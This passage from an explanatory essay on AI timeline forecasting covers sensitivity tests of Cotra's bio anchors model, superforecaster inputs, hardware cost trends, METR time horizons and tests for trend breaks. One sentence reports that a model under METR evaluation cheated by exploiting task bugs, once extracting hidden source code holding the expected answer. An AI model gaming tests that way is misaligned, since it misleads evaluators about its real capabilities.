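| 1 OOM | 50% | 19% | 31 points |
| 0.5 OOM | 50% | 4% | 46 points |

Near the median of a normal distribution, each order of magnitude (OOM) of compute changes the probability by about 40 percentage points divided by the standard deviation in OOM, as long as the shift is small compared with that standard deviation. The first row has about the same probability per OOM near its median as Cotra's distribution. In the last row, the same disagreement about hardware makes an outcome with a 50% chance very unlikely.

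If the distribution is narrow, the hardware rate matters only in the few years when affordable computation passes through the distribution. At 0.42 OOM a year, computation takes about 3 years to cross the middle 80% of a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 OOM, and about 37 years if the standard deviation is 6 OOM. If affordable computation in 2050 were 3 OOM above the median, the narrower distribution would give a probability of almost 100% at either halving time. With the wider distribution, the longer halving time would lower the probability from 69% to 64%.

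The median date is delayed by the same amount whether a forecaster's distribution is narrow or wide. With a narrow distribution, the probability for 2050 can therefore change greatly even though the expected date moves by only two or three years.

A forecaster can narrow a distribution by discarding anchors. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that the time horizons of recent AI systems have ruled out the shortest anchor and that horizons of years are probably unnecessary, which leaves the human brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days as the most plausible. It adds that keeping only this anchor barely changes the model's estimates, because the highest and lowest ones cancel out.

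Using only Cotra's medium-horizon anchor narrows the spread of the forecast a great deal, because that anchor covers only three orders of magnitude (OOM) of horizon. If the horizon were the only uncertainty, each OOM would hold 33 percentage points of probability. Losing 0.86 OOM while affordable computation was passing through this range would then lower the probability by up to 29 points, compared with about 5 in the full model. Uncertainty about the brain's computation and about how efficiently a neural network learns would reduce the loss, though probably not to 5 points.

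The criticism of Cotra's report that Christiano found most plausible also leads to a narrower distribution. He thought someone could reasonably judge from the capabilities of current AI systems that transformative AI isn't far off. The next most plausible criticism, he thought, was that someone could judge from the same systems that it probably isn't close. Either judgement moves probability out of part of the range and into the rest. If a forecaster decides that the requirement lies within the next 3 OOM, each of those OOM holds about 33 percentage points, and it becomes worth knowing whether hardware will supply one of them a few years late.

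## Testing which inputs move the forecast and how uncertain they are

A forecaster can test how much an input matters by replacing it and rerunning the model. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute did this with Cotra's model, using the superforecasters' answers from the 2022 tournament. The probability that the computation for transformative AI will be affordable by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%, and the median date moved from about 2050 to about 2090.

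### Replacing Cotra's inputs

| | Cotra (2020) | Superforecasters, median | Most aggressive | Most conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Halving time of the price of computation | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 2.6 years | 7.5 years |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | $35 million | $70 million | $10 million |
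| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 6.7 years | 11.2 years |
| Halving time of the requirement | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years | 1.5 years | 3.4 years |
| **Probability by 2030** | 8% | 3% | 6% | 1% |
| **Probability by 2050** | 46% | 20% | 32% | 7% |
| **Probability by 2100** | 78% | 60% | 71% | 31% |
| **Median date** | About 2050 | About 2090 | About 2065 | After 2100 |

According to Hadshar, the biggest cause of the difference between the superforecasters' and Cotra's forecasts was the doubling time of spending. The superforecasters' largest training run grows from $35 million to about $280 million by 2050, while Cotra's reaches her spending limit, about $510 billion by then. Many superforecasters started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier. Some argued that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years, or that nobody would want a run to last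 more than a few months. Cotra instead worked backwards from what a company would pay if it expected the result to be transformative.

The "most aggressive" column isolates the effect of spending fairly well. By 2050 its hardware gives almost three times as much computation per dollar as Cotra's, and its compute requirement falls faster for every anchor. Only its spending is lower, yet its probability for 2050 is 32%, compared with her 46%. Lower spending therefore reduces the probability by at least 14 percentage points.

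Hadshar treats the range from 7% to 32% as a 90% interval for the median estimate. Each superforecaster gave 5th and 95th percentiles as well as a median. The aggressive column combines the group's medians for the optimistic end of every question, and the conservative column combines those for the pessimistic end. This gives a true 90% range only if the inputs move together perfectly. If they were independent, the chance of hardware, spending and algorithms all falling in their optimistic 5% would be 1 in 8,000, and the range would be too wide. The range also leaves out uncertainty about the compute requirement, which Hadshar took from Cotra unchanged. With a low enough requirement, even the superforecasters' inputs would be consistent with transformative AI arriving very soon.

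The tournament also included experts on AI and other existential risks. Their forecasts were typically about an order of magnitude closer to Cotra's but produced similar results in the model. The exception was their most aggressive set of inputs, which gave 51% by 2050.

None of the tournament's questions asked for exactly what the model needs:

- **Hardware prices.** The superforecasters forecast a chip's retail price at release. Cotra's 2022 starting value allows for big buyers paying two to three times less. Her halving time also includes gains specific to machine learning, such as cutting the cost of moving data around a chip, which the question left out.
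- **Spending.** The forecast was for 2024, a year before Cotra's starting date. She also thought unreleased models could cost two to eight times as much to train as published ones. The question covered unreleased models, but the superforecasters didn't discuss them.
- **Algorithms.** The question covered progress on one image-recognition test up to 2030. Hadshar had to apply the inferred rate to transformative AI until 2100.

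The growth rates are also sensitive to errors in individual forecasts, because Hadshar inferred the hardware and spending rates from two forecasts each, for 2024 and 2050. Some superforecasters relied on outdated data and predicted prices higher than those already available. If the group had doubled its figure for FLOP per dollar in 2024 and kept its forecast for 2050, the implied halving time for the price of compute would have been 4.9 years instead of 4.1. But forecasters who learned that chips were already twice as good value would probably have revised their 2050 forecast too, so the correction could lengthen or shorten the halving time.

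### Changing one input at a time

Hadshar changed five inputs at once, so the fall from 46% to 20% doesn't show how much the price of computation matters. Three of the changes made the forecast more pessimistic, while the other two, the superforecasters' higher starting value for FLOP per dollar and faster algorithmic progress, made it slightly more optimistic.

To isolate the effect of the price rate, a forecaster would change the halving time from 2.5 to 4.1 years, keep every other input at Cotra's value and record the probability for several dates. They would then restore the halving time and repeat the process with the next input.

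Hadshar's comparison with Cotra gives no such result for the price rate, but we can estimate one. The table below assumes that spending doubles every two years until it reaches Cotra's limit, as in her report, and that each OOM of computation is worth 6.3 percentage points, the average from nostalgebraist's figures. The median date is the year when a developer can afford about 3.5 × 10³² FLOP, roughly the median in both Cotra's forecast and the superforecasters' version.

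| Inputs changed from Cotra's values | Computation lost by 2050 | Probability by 2050 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46% | 2052 |
| Price halves every 4.1 years | 1.2 OOM | 39% | 2066 |
| Largest run costs $35 million in 2025 | 0.4 OOM | 43% | 2052 |
| Spending doubles every 8.4 years | 1.8 OOM | 35% | 2063 |
| Both spending changes | 3.3 OOM | 25% | 2072 |
| All the superforecasters' inputs | 4.2 OOM | 20% | 2090 |

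The first and last rows use the model's published probabilities. The other rows are approximations, but the conversion used for them fits the published results well. The superforecasters' three sets of inputs give developers 2.3, 4.2 and 6.1 OOM less computation in 2050 than Cotra's inputs do, and the reported probabilities fall by 6.1 to 6.4 percentage points per OOM.

The price rate alone accounts for about 7 of the 26 points. It affects the probability for 2050 less than the growth of spending does, but it affects the median date slightly more. A forecaster who tests only one output could therefore rank the inputs wrongly for another.

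The effects of the single changes also don't add up to their combined effect. Starting at $35 million lowers the 2050 forecast by 0.4 OOM and slower growth in spending lowers it by 1.8, but together they lower it by 3.3. Cotra's limit on spending causes the difference. A budget that starts low but doubles every two years has almost caught up with the limit by 2050, so the low start hardly matters. If the budget also grows slowly, it never catches up. Testing inputs one at a time misses such interactions, so a forecaster should also change them in pairs, especially when one of them can reach a limit in the model.

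The effect of changing the halving time also depends on the other inputs. With Cotra's other inputs, lengthening it from 2.5 to 4.1 years delays the median by about 14 years. With the superforecasters' other inputs, shortening it from 4.1 to 2.5 years brings the median forward by about 20 years, from 2090 to 2071. The effect is larger with the superforecasters' inputs because the budgets they assume grow so slowly that hardware supplies two-thirds of the growth in physical computation, and under the share-of-growth rule an input with a larger share has a larger effect.

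Hadshar's comparison comes closest to a published single-input test in an appendix on algorithms. Cotra had lengthened the halving times measured on narrow tasks because she expected slower progress towards transformative AI. Hadshar estimated that this adjustment multiplied the halving times by about 1.7. Applying the same factor to the superforecasters' halving time raised it from 1.6 to 2.7 years but barely changed the results.

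This doesn't mean that algorithmic progress is unimportant. Cotra caps how far the requirement can fall. At a halving time of 1.6 years, the medium-horizon anchor uses up its 3 OOM in 16 years. At 2.7 years, it has gained almost 2.8 OOM by 2050, so the slower rate makes little difference by then. The cap hides the effect of the rate, and a proper test would vary both. This matters because Cotra's biggest error turned out to be about algorithmic progress, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

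Epoch AI's Direct Approach model estimates the compute requirement from how AI performance improves with scale. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) repeated the exercise with that model. It changed only the inputs for spending and algorithms, because the hardware question didn't match any of the model's inputs.

| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
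|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Algorithmic progress (OOM a year) | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Probability by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

The median moved by 29 years with no change in the price of computation. Growth in spending had the largest effect, closely followed by algorithmic progress. Current spending had very little effect, since $60 million and $35 million differ by only 0.23 orders of magnitude. The superforecasters were more optimistic about algorithms than Cotra but much more pessimistic than Epoch AI, so using their estimate makes Cotra's forecast earlier and Epoch AI's later. A sensitivity test measures the effect of changing an input from one particular value to another, so its result doesn't apply to a model with a different starting value.

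The Direct Approach model draws its inputs at random from ranges, so its results vary slightly between runs. Hadshar averaged five runs for each set of inputs. Using the same random draws before and after a small change helps to test its effect, since a difference of a point or two might otherwise come from the draws.

### Point estimates and distributions

Cotra's main forecast uses one value for each trend, although she also tried conservative and aggressive alternatives. In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, Barnett objected that the final distribution, with its median of about 2052, would be much wider if the model allowed for uncertainty about hardware, spending and algorithms. He didn't think the model should narrow anyone's uncertainty much, and he had long estimated that AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away.

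The alternatives Cotra tried show some of the missing uncertainty. Karnofsky wrote that the different versions of the analysis all pointed to transformative AI this century. Barnett replied that the conservative version has its median right at 2100, so the claim was true "by the slimmest of margins". Running a few versions shows how much the forecast can change, but calculating an overall probability also requires deciding how likely each version is.

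Marius Hobbhahn also produced several versions of the forecast in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, including an aggressive one and a best guess. He lowered the estimate of computation needed relative to the human brain, assumed faster algorithmic progress and changed the weights on some anchors. His changes made the forecast date earlier, whereas Barnett's assumption of slower hardware progress would make it later. A forecaster who takes both seriously needs to give weight to both earlier and later dates.

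A joint test gives every uncertain input a probability distribution. The forecaster draws a value for each input, runs the model, records the probability for each year, and repeats this thousands of times. The average of the recorded probabilities for each year is the overall forecast. To see how much one input contributes to the spread of the results, the forecaster can fix it at a central value and check how much the spread narrows.

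A version with three halving times is small enough to do by hand. Suppose a forecaster puts 25% on 1.7 years (recent AI chip sales), 50% on 2.5 years (Cotra) and 25% on 4.1 years (the superforecasters). There are at least three ways to summarise this with a single number, and they disagree:

| What the forecaster averages | Equivalent halving time | Extra computation per dollar after 25 years |
|---|---|---|
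| The three halving times | 2.70 years | 610 times |
| The three yearly rates | 2.45 years | 1,180 times |
| The three growth factors | 1.95 years | 7,200 times |

As in the earlier example with two halving times, averaging the rates gives the average gain in OOM by a fixed date. Averaging the halving times gives the average wait if hardware is the only trend, because the wait is then proportional to the halving time. Averaging the growth factors gives the average amount of computation a dollar will buy, but 93% of that average comes from the fastest scenario, so using it in a forecast is almost like assuming that scenario is certain.

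If hardware alone had to improve by 4 orders of magnitude, it would take 23 years in the fast case, 33 in the middle case and 54 in the slow case. The average wait is 36 years, longer than the middle case, because the slow case arrives about 21 years after the middle one and the fast case only about 11 years before it.

A commenter replied to Barnett that more uncertainty should also make early dates more likely, because it thickens both ends of the distribution. The three halving times show that this is right. Suppose hardware needs to improve by some amount by 2050, and the forecaster knows that amount to within a standard deviation of 0.5 OOM:

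| Median improvement required | Probability using the average rate | Probability using all three rates |
|---|---|---|
| 4 OOM | 3% | 21% |
| 2 OOM | 98% | 83% |

Uncertainty about the rate of progress raises the estimated chance of success when success looks unlikely at the average rate, because progress might be faster, and lowers it when success looks nearly certain, because progress might be slower. Barnett's objection and the commenter's reply describe one of these cases each.

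In Cotra's model, however, the effect is small. The three halving times give gains of 4.4, 3.0 and 1.8 OOM after 25 years, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 OOM. Near its middle, her distribution of compute requirements is close to normal, with a standard deviation of about 6 OOM. The standard deviations of independent quantities combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so adding the hardware uncertainty raises the total only from 6 to 6.07 OOM. Adding a further 2 OOM of uncertainty about spending would raise it to 6.4 OOM.

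So Barnett was right that fixed rates make the forecast too confident, but fixing the hardware rate makes the 2050 forecast only slightly more confident. His other objection, that Cotra's rate was too fast, matters more because a slower rate moves the centre of the forecast. The commenter was mainly interested in 2030, where uncertainty about rates matters even less. After five years, the fastest and slowest of the three halving times differ by only 0.5 OOM, which corresponds to about one percentage point of probability in that part of Cotra's distribution.

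### Inputs with a common cause

A joint test can still be badly wrong if it draws inputs independently when the same event would affect several of them. A war over Taiwan could raise chip prices and disrupt AI companies' spending plans. If AI became very profitable, companies would have more money for training runs, chip research and better algorithms. Under Wright's law, slower spending would itself slow the fall in prices.

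Suppose the yearly growth rates for hardware, spending and algorithms each have a standard deviation of 0.03 OOM. After 25 years, each contributes a standard deviation of 0.75 OOM to the forecast. If the three rates are independent, their errors partly cancel and the total standard deviation is 1.3 OOM. If one cause drives all three, the total is 2.25 OOM. The average total gain is the same in both cases, so a forecaster who looked only at the average wouldn't notice that they had wrongly assumed independence.

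Drawing inputs independently can make extreme outcomes look too unlikely. If slow hardware progress and slow spending growth each have a 25% chance, independent draws produce both about 6% of the time. If the same slump would cause both, the chance of both is 25%. The superforecasters' result, with slow progress in both, is the kind of outcome whose probability independent draws would understate.

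It isn't always clear whether slower hardware progress would mean slower or faster algorithmic progress. Barnett argued in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* that anyone who lowers the hardware forecast should consider lowering the algorithmic one too. Some superforecasters suggested the opposite, that developers short of computation would work harder on efficiency. Barnett accepted that they would have more reason to innovate but pointed out that they would also have less hardware for testing ideas, which he considered one of the main bottlenecks.

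If Barnett is right, hardware and algorithms tend to be slow together, and independent draws understate the uncertainty. If efficiency work makes up for scarce hardware, the errors partly cancel and independent draws overstate it. A forecaster can handle this by first drawing a cause, such as a boom or slump in AI investment, and then drawing each rate from a range suited to it. Because the evidence here doesn't settle how the rates are linked, it also helps to run the model both with them moving together and with them moving in opposite directions.

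### Forecast errors for past technologies

The weights in the example above were guesses. A forecaster can get a more objective range by checking how badly past cost trends have predicted later costs. With the size of the yearly shocks included, Farmer and Lafond's formula is:

expected squared error ≈ K² × (t + t²/m)

As before, t is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes in the record. K is the typical size of a year's unpredictable change in the logarithm of cost. The two terms in the brackets are equal when t equals m, so the misjudged rate causes more error than the shocks once the forecast covers more years than the record.

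In this model, the estimated rate depends only on the first and last costs in the record, because the values in between cancel out. A longer record makes the long-run rate more certain, but collecting data more often doesn't. Epoch AI's twelve quarters of chip sales span less than three years from first to last, so error in the estimated rate would account for about 90% of the expected squared error in a 25-year forecast based on them.

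Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on past data. For each year, they estimated each technology's rate from the previous five yearly changes, forecast its later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as expected.

This seems to happen because good and bad years tend to cluster, so shocks cancel less often than the simple formula assumes. Farmer and Lafond added a term for this and found that a correlation parameter of 0.63 matched the errors at nearly all horizons. A direct estimate from the cost records gave only 0.25, which fitted much worse. Because they chose 0.63 to fit the errors, the match is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, but it is still impressive that one number worked for 20 horizons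 and dozens of technologies.

Forecast errors also shrank roughly as predicted when the record grew from 4 to 16 yearly changes, which suggests that old data usually remained useful. This supports Cotra's decision not to rely only on the slow decade before her report.

The formula could be slightly optimistic for computing, for two reasons. First, at horizons beyond about 11 years, costs tended to fall more slowly than forecast, though the data for those horizons is thin. Second, Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement over the full record. A forecaster partway through that record wouldn't have known which technologies to drop, so the test leaves out some cases where an apparent trend didn't last.

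To apply the method to computing, a forecaster needs a value for K. Farmer and Lafond found that costs were less predictable for technologies that improved faster. On their fitted line, a halving time of 2.5 years corresponds to a K of about 0.23, close to their figure of 0.24 for transistors. Epoch AI's study of GPU prices from 2006 to 2021 covers about 15 yearly changes and found a similar halving time. With those values and the correlation of 0.63, the errors look like this:

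| Years ahead | Expected gain in FLOP per dollar | Standard deviation of the error | Share from misjudging the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 OOM | 0.3 OOM | 25% |
| 10 | 1.2 OOM | 0.5 OOM | 40% |
| 15 | 1.8 OOM | 0.7 OOM | 50% |
| 25 | 3.0 OOM | 1.1 OOM | 63% |
| 50 | 6.0 OOM | 2.0 OOM | 77% |

The last two rows go beyond the 20 years that Farmer and Lafond tested, so they are less reliable than the others. The 50-year row also leaves out any ceiling, which would cut off the largest gains.

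For 25 years ahead, a 90% range based on the historical record runs from about 1 to 5 OOM of gains, equivalent to steady halving times of about 7 years and 1.5 years. The superforecasters' range was 2.6 to 7.5 years. Its slow end is close to the historical one, but they gave much less weight to fast progress. Even their fastest halving time, 2.6 years, was slightly slower than Cotra's central estimate.

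Hardware uncertainty with a standard deviation of 1.1 OOM makes little difference when the requirement distribution is as wide as Cotra's, but it matters a great deal when the distribution is narrow. In the earlier example of a forecaster with a standard deviation of 0.5 OOM, the probability for 2050 fell from 50% to 4% when the halving time changed from 2.5 to 3.5 years. That calculation treated each halving time as certain. Adding the hardware uncertainty raises the standard deviation to 1.2 OOM, and the same change in the central halving time then lowers the probability from 50% to about 24%.

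## When the doubling time itself changes

The forecasts so far assume that the doubling time is uncertain but constant. It can also shorten or lengthen during the forecast period, and over enough doublings even a small, steady change affects the result more than the starting value does.

### The effect of a steady drift

Suppose a quantity takes 4 months to double. At a constant pace, ten doublings take 40 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, ten take 26 months, and if each takes 10% more, they take 64. In general, n doublings take

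T × (1 − kⁿ) ÷ (1 − k)

where T is the length of the first doubling and k is the ratio of each doubling time to the one before it (0.9 or 1.1 here).

| Doublings | Total growth | Each 10% shorter | Constant | Each 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000-fold | 26 months | 40 months | 64 months |
| 20 | 1 million-fold | 35 months | 80 months | 229 months |
| 30 | 1 billion-fold | 38 months | 120 months | 658 months |

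When each doubling takes less time than the last, kⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total time never exceeds T ÷ (1 − k), or 40 months. The formula fits infinitely many doublings into the time that ten would take at a constant pace, and the projected quantity becomes infinite in month 40.

Real growth cannot become infinite at month 40, as the formula implies. Under the formula, the 50th doubling would take about 17 hours and the 100th about five minutes. Developers need longer than that to train and test a new AI system, and a hard limit would probably stop the growth much earlier. The formula therefore stops applying sometime before month 40, and its infinite value is not a forecast of an extraordinary event then.

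The date when the formula reaches infinity is also very sensitive to how fast the doubling time shrinks. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, instead of 10% less, ten doublings take 32 months instead of 26, but the formula reaches infinity at month 80 instead of month 40. Forecasters who disagree slightly about the record so far can therefore disagree by more than three years about when the formula breaks down.

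### METR's time horizons

Forecasters now use doubling times for AI capabilities as well as for the price of computation. They usually measure capabilities by time horizon, the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

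Researchers timed skilled professionals on most of a set of 170 tasks, mainly in software, and estimated the times for the rest. They then had AI models attempt the same tasks and fitted a curve for each model relating its success rate to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the model's predicted success rate is 50%. It measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model works.

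OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of 2 seconds, and its o3 (2025) had one of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The horizon for 80% success doubled about as fast but was four to six times shorter. At that pace, models reach 80% success on tasks of a given length 14 to 18 months after they reach 50%.

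METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) repeated the analysis with 228 tasks. The doubling time was still 196 days over the whole period, but 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. As with chip prices, the result depends heavily on which years are included. The next table shows how long it would take to go from a horizon of 12 hours, about the level of the best models in February 2026, to a working month. Kwa and colleagues define a working month as 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings away.

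| Doubling time | Period behind it | Wait | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019–2025 | 26 months | April 2028 |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 16 months | June 2027 |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 11 months | January 2027 |

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, made a similar change in its April 2026 forecast, shortening its assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to about 4. In a simple extrapolation from 12 hours, this cuts the time to reach a working month from 21 months to 15. The group also revised other inputs, so the doubling time accounts for only part of the shift in its published dates. Measuring its effect would require rerunning the group's model with only the doubling time changed.

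Some of the apparent acceleration in METR's figures came from the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones, and since 2024 it was 109 days on the old tasks and 89 on the new ones. The new tasks lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. For example, the estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 minutes to 320. The implied doubling time between those two models, released about two years apart, fell from nearly five months to under four.

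METR thinks the new tasks are an improvement. But the interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023 applies to this kind of task, and a suite with a different mix could give a different trend.

### Measuring the newest models

The newest models influence a fit to recent data the most, and they are also the hardest to measure. Measuring a model requires plenty of tasks that it fails, and METR was running out of them. Its January suite had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. From May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

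METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warns that the results also depend more on the method of analysis as models get through most of the suite. Correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected older models less. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result also depended heavily on how the evaluators treated runs in which the model cheated by exploiting bugs or breaking a task's rules. In one case it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

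These errors matter most over short periods. Suppose the horizon has really been doubling every 89 days, but the latest measurement is too high or too low by a factor of two. Comparing the first and last values of a two-year record would give a doubling time of 79 or 101 days. A six-month record would give 60 or 173 days.

A doubling time estimated from a few months of data can mislead. In February 2026, the blogger Akimakimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, calculated a doubling time of 45.5 days from the previous six months of METR's data. METR's own estimate for the period since 2023 was 123 days at the time, and it barely changed in a later version, for which Poleg, in *Old/New*, gives about 129 days.

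METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, when it published its newest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days.

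This allows a rough test of the earlier rates. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, seven months after the 12-hour starting point:

| Doubling time | Predicted horizon in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| 45.5 days | 290 hours |
| 89 days | 62 hours |
| 131 days | 36 hours |
| 207 days | 24 hours |

A working week is about 40 hours. If that figure refers to 50% success, it is closest to the 131-day prediction and far below the 45.5-day one. It can't distinguish among the other three predictions, because the task suite has changed and even a good measurement could be wrong by a factor of two.

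The old trend seems to have been too slow. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra, who now works at METR, calculated early in 2026 that the 2019–2025 pace implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year.

The trend also describes well-specified software tasks, so a forecaster interested in research jobs can't simply apply its doubling time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the horizon for OpenAI's real internal work, at 80% success, grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

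### If compute growth slows

The doubling time could also lengthen. Time horizons grew while developers were rapidly increasing the computation they used, and chip supply or money might not allow that to continue. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled what would happen. Their model has two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

yearly change in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

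C is training compute and A is the gain from better algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. E is the compute researchers use for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

If E grows at a steady rate, A settles into growing at λ/β times that rate. Slower growth in compute therefore also slows the algorithms, as Barnett argued. If training and experimental compute grow in proportion, the result is

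growth rate of horizon = e × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

where e is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. With their estimates of 0.454 for e and 0.95 for λ/β, the multiplier is about 0.89. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, which doubles its doubling time.

Because algorithmic progress is linked to compute, a slowdown in compute growth is more serious than in Cotra's model, where algorithms improve independently of compute. At the recent growth rates used earlier, 0.70 OOM a year from compute and 0.48 from algorithms, a gap of 4.4 OOM closes in 3.7 years. If compute growth halves and algorithmic progress continues at the same rate, the gap takes 5.3 years to close. If algorithmic progress halves too, it takes 7.5 years.

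To forecast time horizons, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, which stays close to the past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. They assumed that compute would keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate. Under this forecast, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies.

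Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of their doublings happen after the slowdown. If the doubling time goes from 7 months to 14, a milestone two doublings past the change comes 14 months late, and one four doublings past it comes 28 months late.

The model assumes that compute, rather than researchers' labour, limits algorithmic progress. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems keep speeding up their own improvement without more hardware. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. If compute growth halves but OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding large amounts of AI labour could change the result much more.

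Whitfill and colleagues also assumed that e stays constant. They tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in size but share the same algorithms. On logarithmic axes, the horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line, with a similar slope for both families. It levelled off slightly for the largest models, though, and two families aren't much evidence. If the levelling off is real, a slowdown would delay a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

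Recent data fits the model less well. If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, a fall in the doubling time from 207 days to 89 requires compute to grow 2.3 times as fast. Epoch AI's estimate of 0.7 OOM a year covers the whole period since 2020 and shows no such jump. Either something besides compute has sped up progress, or part of the acceleration comes from how METR measures it.

### Telling a break from noise

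Splitting a noisy record in two almost always gives two different slopes. A Chow test checks whether the difference is larger than chance would explain, by comparing how well one line fits the whole record with how well two separate lines fit its parts.

The test is misleading if the analyst picks the date with the most impressive break and then treats it as if it had been chosen in advance. If the analyst tried ten independent dates, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower but still well above 5%, and the test has to account for the number of dates tried and how much they overlap.

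*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much computing time AI models need to match a human expert's score on a benchmark of designing machine-learning experiments. Efficiency on this measure doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months afterwards. A test that allowed for the date of the break being unknown gave a probability below 0.001 of seeing such a break by chance.

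They also compared the models' final scores with the experts', ignoring the compute used. By this measure, the same runs showed no significant break (p = 0.12), and the scores doubled every 14.6 months throughout. So there is good evidence that models began finding solutions more efficiently, but not that their final solutions started improving faster, though a p-value of 0.12 doesn't prove the trend is constant.

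When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster rate from after the break into the AI Futures Project's model and left its other settings alone, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the new rate will last and that it applies to parts of research the benchmark doesn't measure.

It also helps to check whether the trend changed slope or jumped once. A one-off fourfold jump equals two doublings, so at 207 days per doubling it brings every later milestone forward by about 14 months. A permanently shorter doubling time brings distant milestones forward much more than near ones. Two or three good models in a row can look like either a jump or a change in slope.

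In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the results for Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos, followed by a return to the old rate. He thinks the results for the company's unreleased models rule that out.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that the company's score on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate of the speed-up was about 2, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. METR ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause and attributed roughly 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

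A known cause makes a break more believable because it gives a reason to expect the new rate to continue. But outsiders can't check this one properly. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also thinks growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more exceptional than it is.

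Even a real break in the trend might not last. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic's human workforce can't grow much faster than before, so AI has to give researchers a growing boost to maintain the new pace. She estimates the boost is already very roughly tenfold. If it keeps growing quickly as the models improve, each doubling takes less time than the last, and a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation has the same weakness as the one that reaches infinity in month 40.

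*METR time horizons now 10x year* gives another reason to expect a slowdown. Developers have been spending a fast-growing share of their compute on reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error. That share can't keep growing as fast once it is large, so this source of extra speed would fade.

METR found that an exponential fitted its data much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. But that comparison used models released up to March 2025, so it misses most of the recent acceleration. METR also rejects logistic curves, because nobody has seen the growth slow down yet and small differences in the early data would lead to very different estimates of where it levels off.

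### Reporting a forecast when several trends fit

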